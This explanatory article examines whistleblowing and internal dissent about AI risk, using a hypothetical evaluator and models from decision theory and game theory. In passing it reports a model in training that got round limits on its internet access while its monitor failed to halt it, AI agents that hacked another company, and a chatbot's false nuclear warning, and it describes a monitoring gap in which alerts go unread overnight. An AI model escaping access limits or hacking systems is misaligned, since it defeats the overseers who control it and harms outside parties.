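# Whistleblowing and internal dissent about AI risk in companies and government

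## Who raises concerns about AI risk, and to whom

Whistleblowing about AI risk occurs when someone inside a company or government discloses wrongdoing or danger connected with AI to a person who may be able to stop it. The subject has drawn attention mainly because of frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study for the state's governor, that most of what outsiders know about these companies' practices comes from the companies themselves. An employee who sees a danger may therefore be the only person able to report it.

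Some people raise concerns about AI risk in public. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the two companies were recklessly racing to build systems they cannot fully control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). However, the great majority of employees who report a bad practice tell somebody inside the organisation, according to Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*.

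### Terms

Internal dissent is open disagreement with a decision, voiced inside the organisation. An engineer who argues in a planning meeting that a launch date is too early is dissenting, and usually the objection goes no further. The engineer escalates the objection by taking it to a higher level because the lower one has not resolved it.

Scholars have disagreed about whether reporting wrongdoing inside an organisation counts as whistleblowing. In *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), the organisational researchers Near and Miceli defined whistleblowing as current or former members of an organisation disclosing "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone, inside or outside the organisation, who may be able to act. *The Sound of Silence*, a literature review by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada, calls this perhaps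 the most frequently used definition. Near and Miceli cite other scholars who reserve the word for people who report outside the organisation.

Near and Miceli also use content to distinguish whistleblowing from other forms of dissent. They don't count a member who merely suggests improvements to actions he or she dislikes as a whistleblower. Warnings about AI often fit both categories. A risk analyst (anyone whose job is to assess the dangers of AI and report to decision-makers) may write that a safety test is too weak, and mean it both as a suggestion and as an accusation that the company is exposing the public to danger. A definition suited to AI therefore has to mention danger as well as wrongdoing.

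A protected disclosure is a report that a person cannot legally be punished for making. Whether a report qualifies depends on its content, its recipient and what the person believed. The usual test is reasonable belief, so a person who had good grounds for a report is protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, from a lost promotion to dismissal or a lawsuit. The definition in OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) includes a pattern of isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Disputes can depend on that exclusion, because a bad review after someone raises a concern may be honest feedback or a pretext for punishing them.

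### The people

Inside the companies, model evaluators are often closest to the danger. They test models for abilities such as helping with a cyberattack, and for behaviour their makers did not intend. Security engineers protect the models and the computers they run on. Policy staff write the company's rules for releasing models and the accompanying safety reports. David Robinson did policy work at OpenAI for three and a half years. He led the drafting of its current framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches before he resigned in 2026, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Служител на OpenAI напусна и призова за защити като в АЕЦ*.

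Governments have their own testers, for instance at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (earlier CAISI and, before that, the US AI Safety Institute). Companies also let third-party assessors such as METR examine their models or safety practices. The legal position of outsiders is less settled than that of employees, and Bommasani and colleagues treat whether protection should cover outsiders as a central question.

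Intelligence and defence analysts mostly encounter AI as users. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered classified intercepts and a ship's manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified a Chinese vessel's cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Troops were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials re-examined the intelligence. The Indian Express reported in *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* that CNN learned of the episode from four people familiar with it.

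Many of these people are paid to report danger, unlike a clerk who stumbles on a fraud. Near and Miceli made the same point about internal auditors and ombudsmen, who may have an official duty to report wrongdoing and still feel unofficial pressure to keep quiet. Their example is a Defense Department auditor who complained of an involuntary transfer after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. A risk analyst's first report is also routine. The analyst faces a hard choice when the executive or official who can act on the warning has read it and gone ahead anyway.

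### The route of a concern

People normally raise a concern inside the organisation first and go outside only if that fails. In the 1970s, American activists argued that society's right to know about a risk outweighed an organisation's secrecy. In the 1990s, policymakers in some countries came to prefer that people raise concerns internally first, which could correct malpractice without a public scandal, according to *Whistleblowing and Democratic Values* (2011).

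In a hypothetical case, Lena is an evaluator at a frontier AI company with the same reporting rules as OpenAI. She tests a model that writes and runs code by itself and notices that the monitoring software sends its alerts, which do not stop the run, to a mailbox that nobody reads at night.

Nothing has gone wrong yet, and Lena's observation could easily lead to no action. Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the activity is wrongful and whether to report it, and the organisation then decides whether to halt the activity and whether to punish the observer. They expect people to judge an activity wrongful more readily when the evidence is unambiguous and the activity conflicts with the organisation's own standards. Lena has a gap in a procedure and a company framework that calls, vaguely, for "appropriate" monitoring. Her worry is still realistic.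 Robinson has described a model in training at OpenAI that got round the limits on its internet access. 24 Chasa reported that the monitoring system alerted staff but failed to halt the run automatically, as it should have.

Lena writes a two-page assessment of what the monitor misses, what the model could do before morning, and what a repair would cost. This gives later readers something to check. But colleagues who comment on the draft can soften it, and she may be tempted to leave out the worst case if she cannot quantify the danger. An analyst in an intelligence agency faces the same problems and can also send a classified assessment only to readers with the right clearance.

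Lena next raises the concern with her manager. OpenAI prefers to handle safety concerns in ordinary working discussions because it believes they take a lot of context to evaluate, and it expects managers to pass unresolved issues on promptly. Lena's manager agrees that the gap exists, but the launch is nine days away and the repair would take three weeks, so he doesn't pass the assessment on. Robinson complained of this kind of pressure, saying that the constant movement from one launch to the next kept capable, well-meaning staff from taking enough care.

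Lena can then turn to an internal channel, which at OpenAI means the Compliance team or an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. What happens next depends on how the company classifies her report. If she alleges an intentional breach of safety policy, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people, as this is possible misconduct. If she alleges weak monitoring, OpenAI treats it as an "AI Safety Concern". Compliance then consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It may conclude that the matter is a "business or policy decision" that the right people are already handling. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The company could close Lena's report even if she is right about the monitoring, because an executive had knowingly accepted the risk.

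There is a case for such a rule, because somebody has to make the decision, and Near and Miceli warn that an organisation that condones every challenge to its managers' authority may slide into chaos. The weak point is the lack of recourse after a refusal. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, found no appeal and no direct path to the board for a person who disagrees with the outcome.

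Compliance may send the concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can hold back a release while safety concerns remain open, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. Lena's test, however, runs before any release, so that power may not apply to it. Boards also depend on management for most of what they know, as do the heads of government agencies, who are at the same stage of the route when an official raises a concern.

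Lena can approach a regulator at any time without telling her employer. OpenAI includes the California Attorney General's hotline among the contacts it gives its staff. A government analyst would go to an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct within an agency. Either office may find that no rule covers the problem, or lack the means to check it. *85% экспертов по нацбезопасности требуют надзора за ИИ до развёртывания моделей* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. The respondents pointed to underfunded testing, a lack of independent processes and obstacles to verifying what AI laboratories claim.

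Legislators can demand answers in public. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, US senators asked OpenAI whether it had non-retaliation policies and to whom its whistleblower channels report. In October 2026, Coxon told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). A hearing may eventually lead to a law, but Lena's test will be over long before then.

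Lena's remaining option is the press. She has signed a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids her to share confidential information, and a reporter who cannot see the monitoring logs must decide whether to take her word. The law may not protect her. In the European Union, as OpenAI tells its staff there, it covers disclosure to the media only in limited circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. If her employer dismisses her, she may start the route again with a second complaint, about the dismissal. Near and Miceli describe whistleblowers who did this.

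### How AI risk differs from fraud or pollution

Lena has less to show than a bookkeeper who finds forged invoices, which point to a crime, or a factory worker who can take a sample of polluted river water.

Much of the conduct that worries risk analysts is legal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which clearly creates a risk but may not break any law. Many whistleblower statutes protect only reports of lawbreaking, including California's general statute, as LawAI points out in a comment on the California report. Some laws use wider tests, such as the US federal standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California's newer law on frontier AI protects reports of catastrophic risk, but two whistleblower lawyers call its threshold prohibitively high in Bloomberg Government's *AI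 Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026).

The gravest harms are also uncertain and lie in the future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported. No one can verify such an estimate beforehand by measurement. If the true chance were exactly 10%, an executive who ignored the warning would still appear to have been right nine times in ten. Smaller harms have already happened. The same newspaper describes 700 AI agents inside OpenAI that hacked into another company in the summer of 2026. An analyst can cite an incident like that as evidence, but any claim that catastrophe will follow is still a forecast.

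Near and Miceli open their paper with an employee who reports flaws in a nuclear power plant, where, as with AI, the accident may never happen. The nuclear engineer can compare the plant with settled technical standards and a long operating record, but Lena has neither for her model. Robinson wants AI laboratories to borrow the layered safeguards of nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. If they did, future evaluators would at least have a standard to cite.

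Experts disagree about both the size of the danger and the remedy. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that opposes building superintelligent AI with present methods, expects such an attempt to go "catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and fears centralised control of AI more. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) sets out both positions. Officials are similarly divided. Dozens of current and former officials see at least a 10% chance that humans lose control of AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans*). The journalist Klippenstein's *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?* (2026) reports that US intelligence agencies are much calmer and see AI as a magnifier of existing threats. When a reporter asked President Trump whether he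 was concerned about extinction, he said he was not and that his worry was losing the AI race (Sanger and Volz, *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). A decision-maker who wants to reject a warning can nearly always find a qualified person who also rejects it, and may do so in good faith.

Finally, the evidence is usually a trade secret or classified. OpenAI distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, but Lena can hardly prove her point without the confidential monitoring logs. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives this secrecy as a reason to pay more attention to whistleblowing, since trade secrecy and perhaps copyright block other ways of finding out. Even when a company has invited outside reviewers to ask questions, employees under confidentiality agreements may fear that answering would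 breach their contracts, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In 2024 a group of current and former employees of frontier AI companies asked in an open letter for a "right to warn".

### The evidence and its weak points

Researchers use theoretical models to work out when an employee would speak up and when a decision-maker would listen, but the results depend on what the models assume people want and know. Experiments can isolate a cause, for example by testing whether protection leads more people to report, but participants usually stand to lose only a little money, while a real whistleblower could lose a career. Surveys record what people say they would do, which may differ from what they actually do, and counts of complaints miss everyone who kept silent.

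Company documents record promises, but AIWI cautions that an internal policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim it. Statutes do create rights, but readers cannot learn from the text alone how courts apply them or how many employees could afford to sue.

Case reports give the closest view of events, but they are a selective sample. If Lena's manager had postponed the test and repaired the monitor, no journalist would have heard of her. Near and Miceli noted in 1985 that most case studies dealt with people who had taken their complaints outside the organisation. Public cases therefore over-represent warnings that failed, and anyone who counts them will overestimate how often organisations ignore or punish people who speak up. Public cases also miss people who gave up after the first refusal, and nobody knows whether this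 group is larger or smaller than the group whose warnings were heeded.

AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. That does not follow, because if the great majority of people report internally, they will make up most of the retaliation cases even when both routes are equally dangerous. A fair comparison would also need the number of people who used each route and did not face retaliation, and they are the least likely to appear in any record.

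## Models of why staff speak up or stay silent

Lena, the hypothetical evaluator, found that nobody read her company's monitoring alerts at night, and her manager did not pass on her assessment. She can resign, keep raising the problem or say nothing more. Economists, management scholars and game theorists have each built models of this kind of choice.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two responses to an organisation in decline. Dissatisfied members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, influences which they choose. Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a form of voice.

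Hirschman expected easy exit to weaken voice, because people who can readily leave have less reason to spend months arguing. But managers also have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. A researcher with offers from rival laboratories can therefore make a stronger threat to leave than a colleague with none, and may care less about using it. Hirschman thought loyalty could resolve this conflict, because a loyal member puts off leaving and argues in the meantime.

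Albert Hirschman expected the members of an organization who care most about its quality to leave first, although they would have complained the loudest had they stayed. If the evaluators who worry most about AI risk resign, those who remain will worry less on average, and the company will hear fewer objections without having become any safer.

Some people cannot escape an organisation's output by leaving it. Hirschman's example was a parent who moves a child to a private school but still has to live among people educated in the public schools. An AI researcher who resigns because they fear a catastrophe would still be exposed to it. Hirschman's theory predicts that such a person will stay and argue for longer than an unhappy customer would, or leave in protest, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic.

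### The expected value of speaking

Near and Miceli took their account of the decision from expectancy theory, a theory of motivation in which people weigh how likely each outcome is and how much they want it. In the simplest version only two outcomes matter, an end to the wrongdoing and retaliation. With a term for effort added, the employee speaks if

p × V > r × L + e

Here p is the amount by which speaking up raises the chance of a better outcome, V is what that outcome is worth to the employee, r is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss retaliation would cause, and e is the cost of the effort. V can be expressed in money by asking how much the employee would personally pay to have the problem fixed.

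Suppose Lena has $2 million in vested equity (company shares she has already earned) and fears losing all of it if she faces retaliation. She would give up $500,000 to have the monitor repaired. She thinks going over her manager's head has a 10% chance of getting it repaired and a 20% chance of provoking retaliation, and she counts the effort as a $10,000 cost. Her expected gain is $50,000 and her expected cost is $410,000, so she keeps quiet. The table shows how different reforms would change this calculation. The numbers in this example and the effects in the table are invented.

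| Reform | Term it changes | Expected gain | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $50,000 | $410,000 |
| Right of appeal to the board | p rises from 10% to 40% | $200,000 | $410,000 |
| $1 million reward for a successful report | V rises from $500,000 to $1.5 million | $150,000 | $410,000 |
| Anonymous channel | r falls from 20% to 5% | $50,000 | $110,000 |
| Contract that protects vested equity | L falls from $2 million to $300,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
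| Free legal advice | e falls from $10,000 to $2,000 | $50,000 | $402,000 |

No single reform is enough to make Lena speak. Protecting her equity comes closest, and it works if the company also adds either the anonymous channel or the right of appeal. A single reform might be enough with other numbers, but the example shows how a company could introduce a hotline in good faith and still receive no reports. A reform can also have opposing effects on the decision to speak. Anonymity lowers r, but it may also lower p, because investigators cannot ask an unknown author further questions, and Near and Miceli note that it may affect how credible a complaint seems. A law against retaliation lowers r if it deters employers and lowers L if it compensates victims. A non-disclosure agreement raises L for anyone who reports outside the company, because the company might sue.

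Equity affects the decision even if nobody can take it away. If Lena's warning led to a repair that delayed the launch, and the company's shares fell by 5% as a result, she would lose $100,000 and V would drop to $400,000. A contract that protects her shares from forfeiture would not prevent this loss, but selling them would.

The formula also explains why some people speak up even when they stand to lose a lot. If Lena would give up $5 million to have the monitor repaired, perhaps because she expects the repair to save lives, her expected gain is $500,000 and she speaks up even without any reform. Near and Miceli similarly expect people to report wrongdoing when they think it is important enough to endure retaliation over.

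Near and Miceli gave particular weight to p, the chance that a report will work. They argued that if a report has no chance of working, retaliation is irrelevant, because the observer has no reason to take the risk. They cite a 1981 survey of US federal employees in which about 80% of respondents named effectiveness as one of their two most important motives, and about 40% named protection from retaliation. They also cite studies in which people's willingness to complain in future depended on whether managers' attitudes had changed, not on whether the complainants had suffered retaliation. These studies may understate the effect of fear, because people silenced by fear would not have complained at all.

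They expect a higher p, and so more reports, when the observer can verify the activity, finds it clearly wrong and serious, and knows where to complain. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) supports part of this with data from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations. Those who had seen wrongdoing were more likely to report it if it was serious and the evidence was convincing. By the same logic, staff should be less likely to report concerns based on forecasts about future AI systems than to report forged invoices.

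An employee who depends less on the employer has less to lose, so Near and Miceli expect more reports from people with other job prospects, support from family or friends, or a profession that approves of speaking out. They expect fewer from older staff, who have invested more in the organisation, and from ambitious junior staff.

### Organisational silence

The formula takes Lena's estimates of p and r as given. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, asked where such estimates come from, and why employees across an organisation might keep quiet about a problem most of them can see.

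Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, begins with top managers who fear criticism from subordinates. These managers also tend to believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. They therefore centralise decisions and create few ways for employees to report bad news. Employees notice this, compare impressions and come to believe that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Morrison and Milliken call this shared belief a climate of silence.

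Staff may be wrong about the risk of retaliation. In one of Morrison and Milliken's examples, a person voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. Some colleagues conclude that the dissent was the reason, and the story spreads. If the true chance of retaliation at Lena's company were 5% but gossip had convinced her that it was 20%, she would overestimate her expected loss fourfold. An organisation can therefore produce a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they fear a punishment they have not suffered, even if it has not punished anyone.

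The theory predicts more silence where the same top managers have worked together for years, where the hierarchy has many levels, and where the company hires its leaders from outside. It also predicts a stronger climate of silence where employees depend on one another's work, because they talk more. A young AI company with a flat hierarchy should avoid some of these conditions, but its evaluators and engineers work closely together, so one bad story about speaking up could reach all of them within a day.

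Morrison and Milliken report that 85% of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The figure suggests that silence is common, but it cannot show that managers' beliefs are the cause. A later study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), found that employees most often kept quiet for fear that others would see them in a bad light, damaging relationships they valued. The belief that speaking up would be futile ranked third among the reasons that 40 interviewees gave, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence*.

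That ranking differs from the one in the federal survey, where effectiveness came first. But survey respondents were asked what would lead them to report, while interviewees were asked why they had stayed silent, and 40 people is a small sample. Still, the interviews suggest that L should include modest social losses that no statute covers, such as a reputation for being difficult.

Morrison and Milliken advise managers to prevent silence by regularly asking for bad news, rewarding the people who bring it and offering anonymous channels. They are less hopeful about organisations where staff already stay silent, because employees may be cynical about a sudden invitation to speak, and it may take new top managers to convince them.

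### The volunteer's dilemma

Lena may not be the only person who knows about the mailbox. If nine colleagues have noticed it too, each of them can hope somebody else will report it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985).

In the volunteer's dilemma, n witnesses decide separately whether to report a problem, and a single report is enough to fix it. If anyone reports, everyone gains v, but each person who reports loses c, which is smaller than v. If nobody reports, nobody gains anything. The best outcome is for exactly one witness to report, but the witnesses have no way to agree on which one. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) describes the equilibrium in which each witness stays silent with the same probability, q.

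A witness who reports is certain to receive v − c. A witness who stays silent receives v unless all n − 1 others are silent as well, which happens with probability q^(n−1). The silent witness can therefore expect v × (1 − q^(n−1)). In equilibrium the two amounts must be equal, because otherwise every witness would choose the better option. Setting them equal gives

q^(n−1) = c/v, and so q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1))

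The chance that all n witnesses stay silent is q^n, which equals (c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

If each witness would lose a fifth as much by reporting as they would gain from the repair, then c/v is 0.2. A lone witness would always report, since v is larger than c. With two witnesses, each stays silent 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is 4%. With ten, each stays silent about 84% of the time, and the chance that nobody reports is about 17%. As the group grows, that chance rises toward a limit of c/v, or 20%. Lowering c therefore helps even in a large group. If c/v fell to 0.1, ten witnesses would all stay silent about 8% of the time.

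People volunteer more often than the model predicts. In Diekmann's experiment with students at the University of Mannheim, the cost of volunteering was half the benefit. In equilibrium, 50% of players would hold back in pairs and 84% in groups of five, but only 39% and 72% did.

When costs differ, the equilibrium makes the person with the lowest cost the least likely to act. In Diekmann's illustration, three bystanders watch someone drown, and in equilibrium the two who cannot swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can. Real players did the opposite. When one player in a pair had a cost of 10 and the other a cost of 50, for a benefit of 100, only 5% of the low-cost players held back, compared with 81% of the high-cost players. *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* (Przepiorka and Diekmann, 2018) likewise found that groups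 came to rely on the member with the lowest cost, without any discussion.

A company could use this by giving one named person the duty to report and protecting that person well. The arrangement could also fail. Lena's colleagues may assume that the team's senior researcher, who is rich and famous, will report the problem. If that researcher has ten times as much equity to lose and privately considers reporting too risky, nobody reports.

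The model also assumes that one report is enough, but with warnings about AI it often isn't. An executive may dismiss one worried evaluator but find five harder to ignore. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, found that when reports corroborate one another, people under-report because they cannot be sure that others will come forward. Suppose Lena has one fellow witness, and her company would ignore one report but act on two. If she reports, she loses c for certain and gains v only if her colleague reports too. She should report if she thinks the chance of that is above c/v, which is 20% in the earlier example. The more likely her colleague is to report, the more reason she has to speak, which is the opposite of the volunteer's dilemma.

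The remedy depends on how many reports are needed. If one is enough, somebody has to take responsibility for making it. If several are needed, witnesses have to find each other. Cheng and Hsiaw consider confidential "holding tanks" for this purpose, which could keep Lena's complaint sealed until a second one arrived, but they also show that such policies can fail or backfire. An open letter with many signatures is a public way to address the same coordination problem.

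Two newer models weaken the conclusion that larger groups do worse. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the cost to each volunteer falls as more people volunteer, and if the initial cost is low enough, a larger group may be more likely to succeed. In *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (2024), Battaglini and Palfrey let players' private costs differ and found that the chance of success does not always move in one direction as the group grows, though the average member's welfare always rises. The rise from 4% to 17% therefore applies to witnesses who face identical costs and whose reports don't lower the cost of reporting for others.

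### Incentives particular to risk staff

A risk analyst can reduce danger only by seeing models early and attending the meetings where executives decide about them. An executive who is tired of the analyst's objections can stop inviting the analyst to those meetings instead of firing them. Milliken and colleagues describe how speaking up can have social consequences that reduce an employee's influence in this way. For someone who took the job to prevent a disaster, this loss of influence may be the largest part of L, and a court could hardly restore it.

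Staff who expect to have influence later may see silence as the responsible choice. Suppose Lena expects to work on five more launches, with a 10% chance at each of getting a serious fault fixed. If going to the press would end her career at the company, she would lose those chances, which add up to 0.5 expected fixes. Going to the press would then do more good than staying silent only if it had a better than 50% chance of getting an equally serious fault fixed now.

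The reasoning is sound if the 10% is realistic, which Lena could check by counting how many of her past objections changed anything. But there is always another launch, so the same argument will apply next year. Hirschman saw this among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. The worse they thought the policy was, the more convinced they could become that they had to stay to prevent something worse. Their colleagues treated them as official dissenters, whose objections everyone expected and discounted. They gave up their strongest source of influence, the threat to resign in protest, by accepting that role.

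Loyalty to a mission can have a similar effect. An employee may have joined a company believing that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should build it first. A public accusation could then help a less careful rival, which would reduce V or even make it negative. The employee might be right about this, but anyone with $2 million in the company's shares also has a financial reason to believe it.

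There are only a handful of frontier AI companies, so whether Lena has acceptable alternatives depends on what she wants from a job. Universities, non-profits and third-party assessors might hire her, but usually for less money and with less access to unreleased models. If the frontier companies all regarded her as a leaker, she could be shut out of her speciality entirely. An intelligence analyst who loses a security clearance is in much the same position. But Near and Miceli argue that an organisation has less freedom to retaliate against someone it cannot easily replace. A company short of skilled evaluators may therefore tolerate a lot of criticism from them.

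### The case for loyalty and discretion

Near and Miceli cite case studies in which the great majority of corporate whistleblowers considered themselves very loyal. They first warned management, expecting thanks for keeping the firm out of trouble, and went outside only after managers rebuffed and punished them. Reporting internally first gives the organisation a chance to explain if it is not at fault.

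Lena may well be wrong, because she sees only one mailbox and a second team she has never heard of may be watching the same model at night. The formula counts V as though she were certainly right. If only one in four such warnings were correct, her expected gain would fall from $50,000 to $12,500, and the false alarms would take up other people's time and money, which the formula leaves out. An analyst who escalates every doubt will also find it harder to get a hearing for the serious ones.

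Discretion can protect the public as well as the company. A detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack, or of what its monitors miss, would be useful to an attacker. Colleagues who expect leaks may also write less down and keep evaluators out of candid discussions, so later analysts would know less.

These are good reasons to raise a concern internally first and to keep dangerous details out of any public statement. They are weaker once management has understood the warning and refused to act on a grave danger. At that point, Lena could describe the fault to a regulator without publishing it, and nobody inside would be left to correct her if she were wrong.

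## Models of why decision-makers dismiss warnings

Suppose Lena goes over her manager's head, and her assessment reaches an executive who can postpone the launch. The executive has read many warnings, and most of the launches they concerned went well. Whether the executive can reasonably dismiss hers depends on how often such warnings are right, and on how much harm would come from ignoring a correct warning or postponing the launch over a mistaken one.

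### When a warning is worth acting on

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability based on new evidence. Suppose that 1% of a company's projects have a serious flaw, and that its analysts flag 90% of the flawed projects and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 projects, 10 are flawed, and the analysts flag 9 of them. They also flag 99 of the 990 sound ones. So only 9 of the 108 flagged projects, or about 8.3%, are flawed.

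These analysts are good at their job, and 11 of every 12 warnings they give are still false alarms. An executive who complains that most warnings come to nothing is right, but that alone is not a reason to ignore them. Postponing a project is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Here p is the chance that the project is flawed, H is the harm the flaw would do, and C is the loss from a delay long enough to find and repair it. If H is 20 times C, a delay is justified when p is above 5%, and the executive should postpone every flagged project. Twelve delays would then prevent, on average, harm equal to the loss from 20 delays.

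If the executive bears only half the harm because the rest falls on the public, the threshold rises to 10%, and the executive dismisses the same warning without any arithmetic error. A regulator who would be blamed for a disaster but faces no consequences for delays has the opposite incentive, and may stop projects that ought to go ahead. Political pressure can raise a government official's threshold again.

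Other changes to the example also alter the decision:

| Change to the example | Chance that a flagged project is flawed | Threshold | Postpone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 5% | Yes |
| Executive bears half the harm | 8.3% | 10% | No |
| Executive thinks 0.5% of projects are flawed, not 1% | 4.3% | 5% | No |
| Analysts flag 20% of sound projects, not 10% | 4.3% | 5% | No |
| A second, independent analyst also flags the project | 45% | 5% | Yes |

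The third row matters a great deal for AI because experts disagree about how common grave flaws are and have few past cases to settle the question. So two people can accept the same test result and reach opposite decisions in good faith. The last row holds only if the second analyst's mistakes are independent of Lena's. A colleague who has only read her assessment and agrees with it adds much less.

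The executive could also order a check before deciding. If an equally skilled, independent analyst can examine the project for a tenth of the cost of a delay, the best policy is to postpone only if that analyst flags it too. This policy has an expected cost of about 0.43 C per flagged project, including the harm from flaws the second analyst misses, compared with C for postponing every flagged project and 1.67 C for launching them all. So an executive can be right not to postpone on Lena's warning alone, but wrong to launch without a second check.

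The rule gives less guidance when the possible harm is enormous. If H were a million times C, a one-in-a-million chance of harm would justify a delay, and almost anyone with a frightening story could stop any project. People who fear human extinction may answer that their probability estimates are far higher than that. Their opponents can reply that C should include the grave risks of delay, such as a less careful rival getting ahead. Most of the dispute is then about which numbers to use in the formula.

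### Discounting a biased expert

So far the executive has known exactly how reliable the analysts are. But Lena may want more caution than the executive does, and the executive may suspect her of exaggerating. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different preferences who cannot check the advice.

In a simple version, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The executive wants a level of precaution equal to the danger, while Lena wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the executive took her reports literally, she would report 0.5 when the danger was 0.4. Knowing this, the executive would subtract 0.1, so Lena would add more, and soon the executive could learn nothing from her exact numbers.

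Rough statements can still be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, Lena reports "low" if the danger is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The executive then sets the precaution at the average of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" or 0.65 for "high". At a danger of exactly 0.3, Lena would like a precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to misreport.

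Lena gives the same report for a danger of 0.35 as for one of 0.95, and the executive takes a precaution of 0.65 both times. The response to the worst danger is therefore much too weak, even though nobody has lied or reasoned badly. If Lena wanted precaution at least 0.25 higher than the executive did, no report from her would carry any information.

Sobel and Crawford found that the receiver of information does better, on average, as the receiver's and sender's preferences become more similar. An executive might therefore prefer analysts who share the company's priorities. That would improve communication, but the public may not benefit if the executive gives too little weight to public harm.

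Lena can avoid this problem by giving the executive evidence that can be checked, which the model assumes she does not have. Her monitoring logs would help her more than stronger wording. Resigning might also help, because few people would give up a well-paid job over a danger they did not believe in. But the executive could accept that she is sincere and still doubt the danger, since people who sincerely believe a warning are often wrong.

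### Signals, noise and false alarms

Decision-makers rarely receive a clear warning in isolation. Wohlstetter (1962), in *Pearl Harbor*, studied why the Japanese attack of December 1941 surprised a government that could read Japanese codes. She distinguished signals (clues that point to a particular danger) from noise (the irrelevant or contradictory information around them). Some clues pointed to Hawaii, but many others pointed to South-East Asia, the Soviet Union or local sabotage. It was easy to see which clues mattered only after the attack.

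SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces part of the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to her book. In it, he called Pearl Harbor "a supremely ordinary blunder" and blamed a "poverty of expectations", in which officials prepare for familiar dangers and neglect others. In terms of Bayes' rule, such officials start with too low a probability for the dangers they neglect. If the executive in the earlier example believed only one project in 10,000 was flawed, a flag would raise the probability of a flaw to just 0.09%.

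More information does not necessarily stop leaders from dismissing warnings. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that intelligence failures are inevitable, and that the major ones come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. He doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies would prevent these failures. Requiring analysts to always present the worst case, or somebody to argue against the majority, solves one problem and creates others. Leaders also lack time. Betts noted that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he could not read every analysis relevant to his work.

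Betts repeats a story about a researcher who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Year after year, colleagues warned him that war was coming, and he denied it each time. "I was only wrong twice," he said. If he heard one such warning a year, he was right about 96% of the time, but the two exceptions were the world wars. Under the rule above, preparing for war every year would have been worthwhile if it prevented harm in each world war worth more than about 24 times the cost of a year's preparation. His accuracy doesn't show whether preparation would have prevented that much harm.

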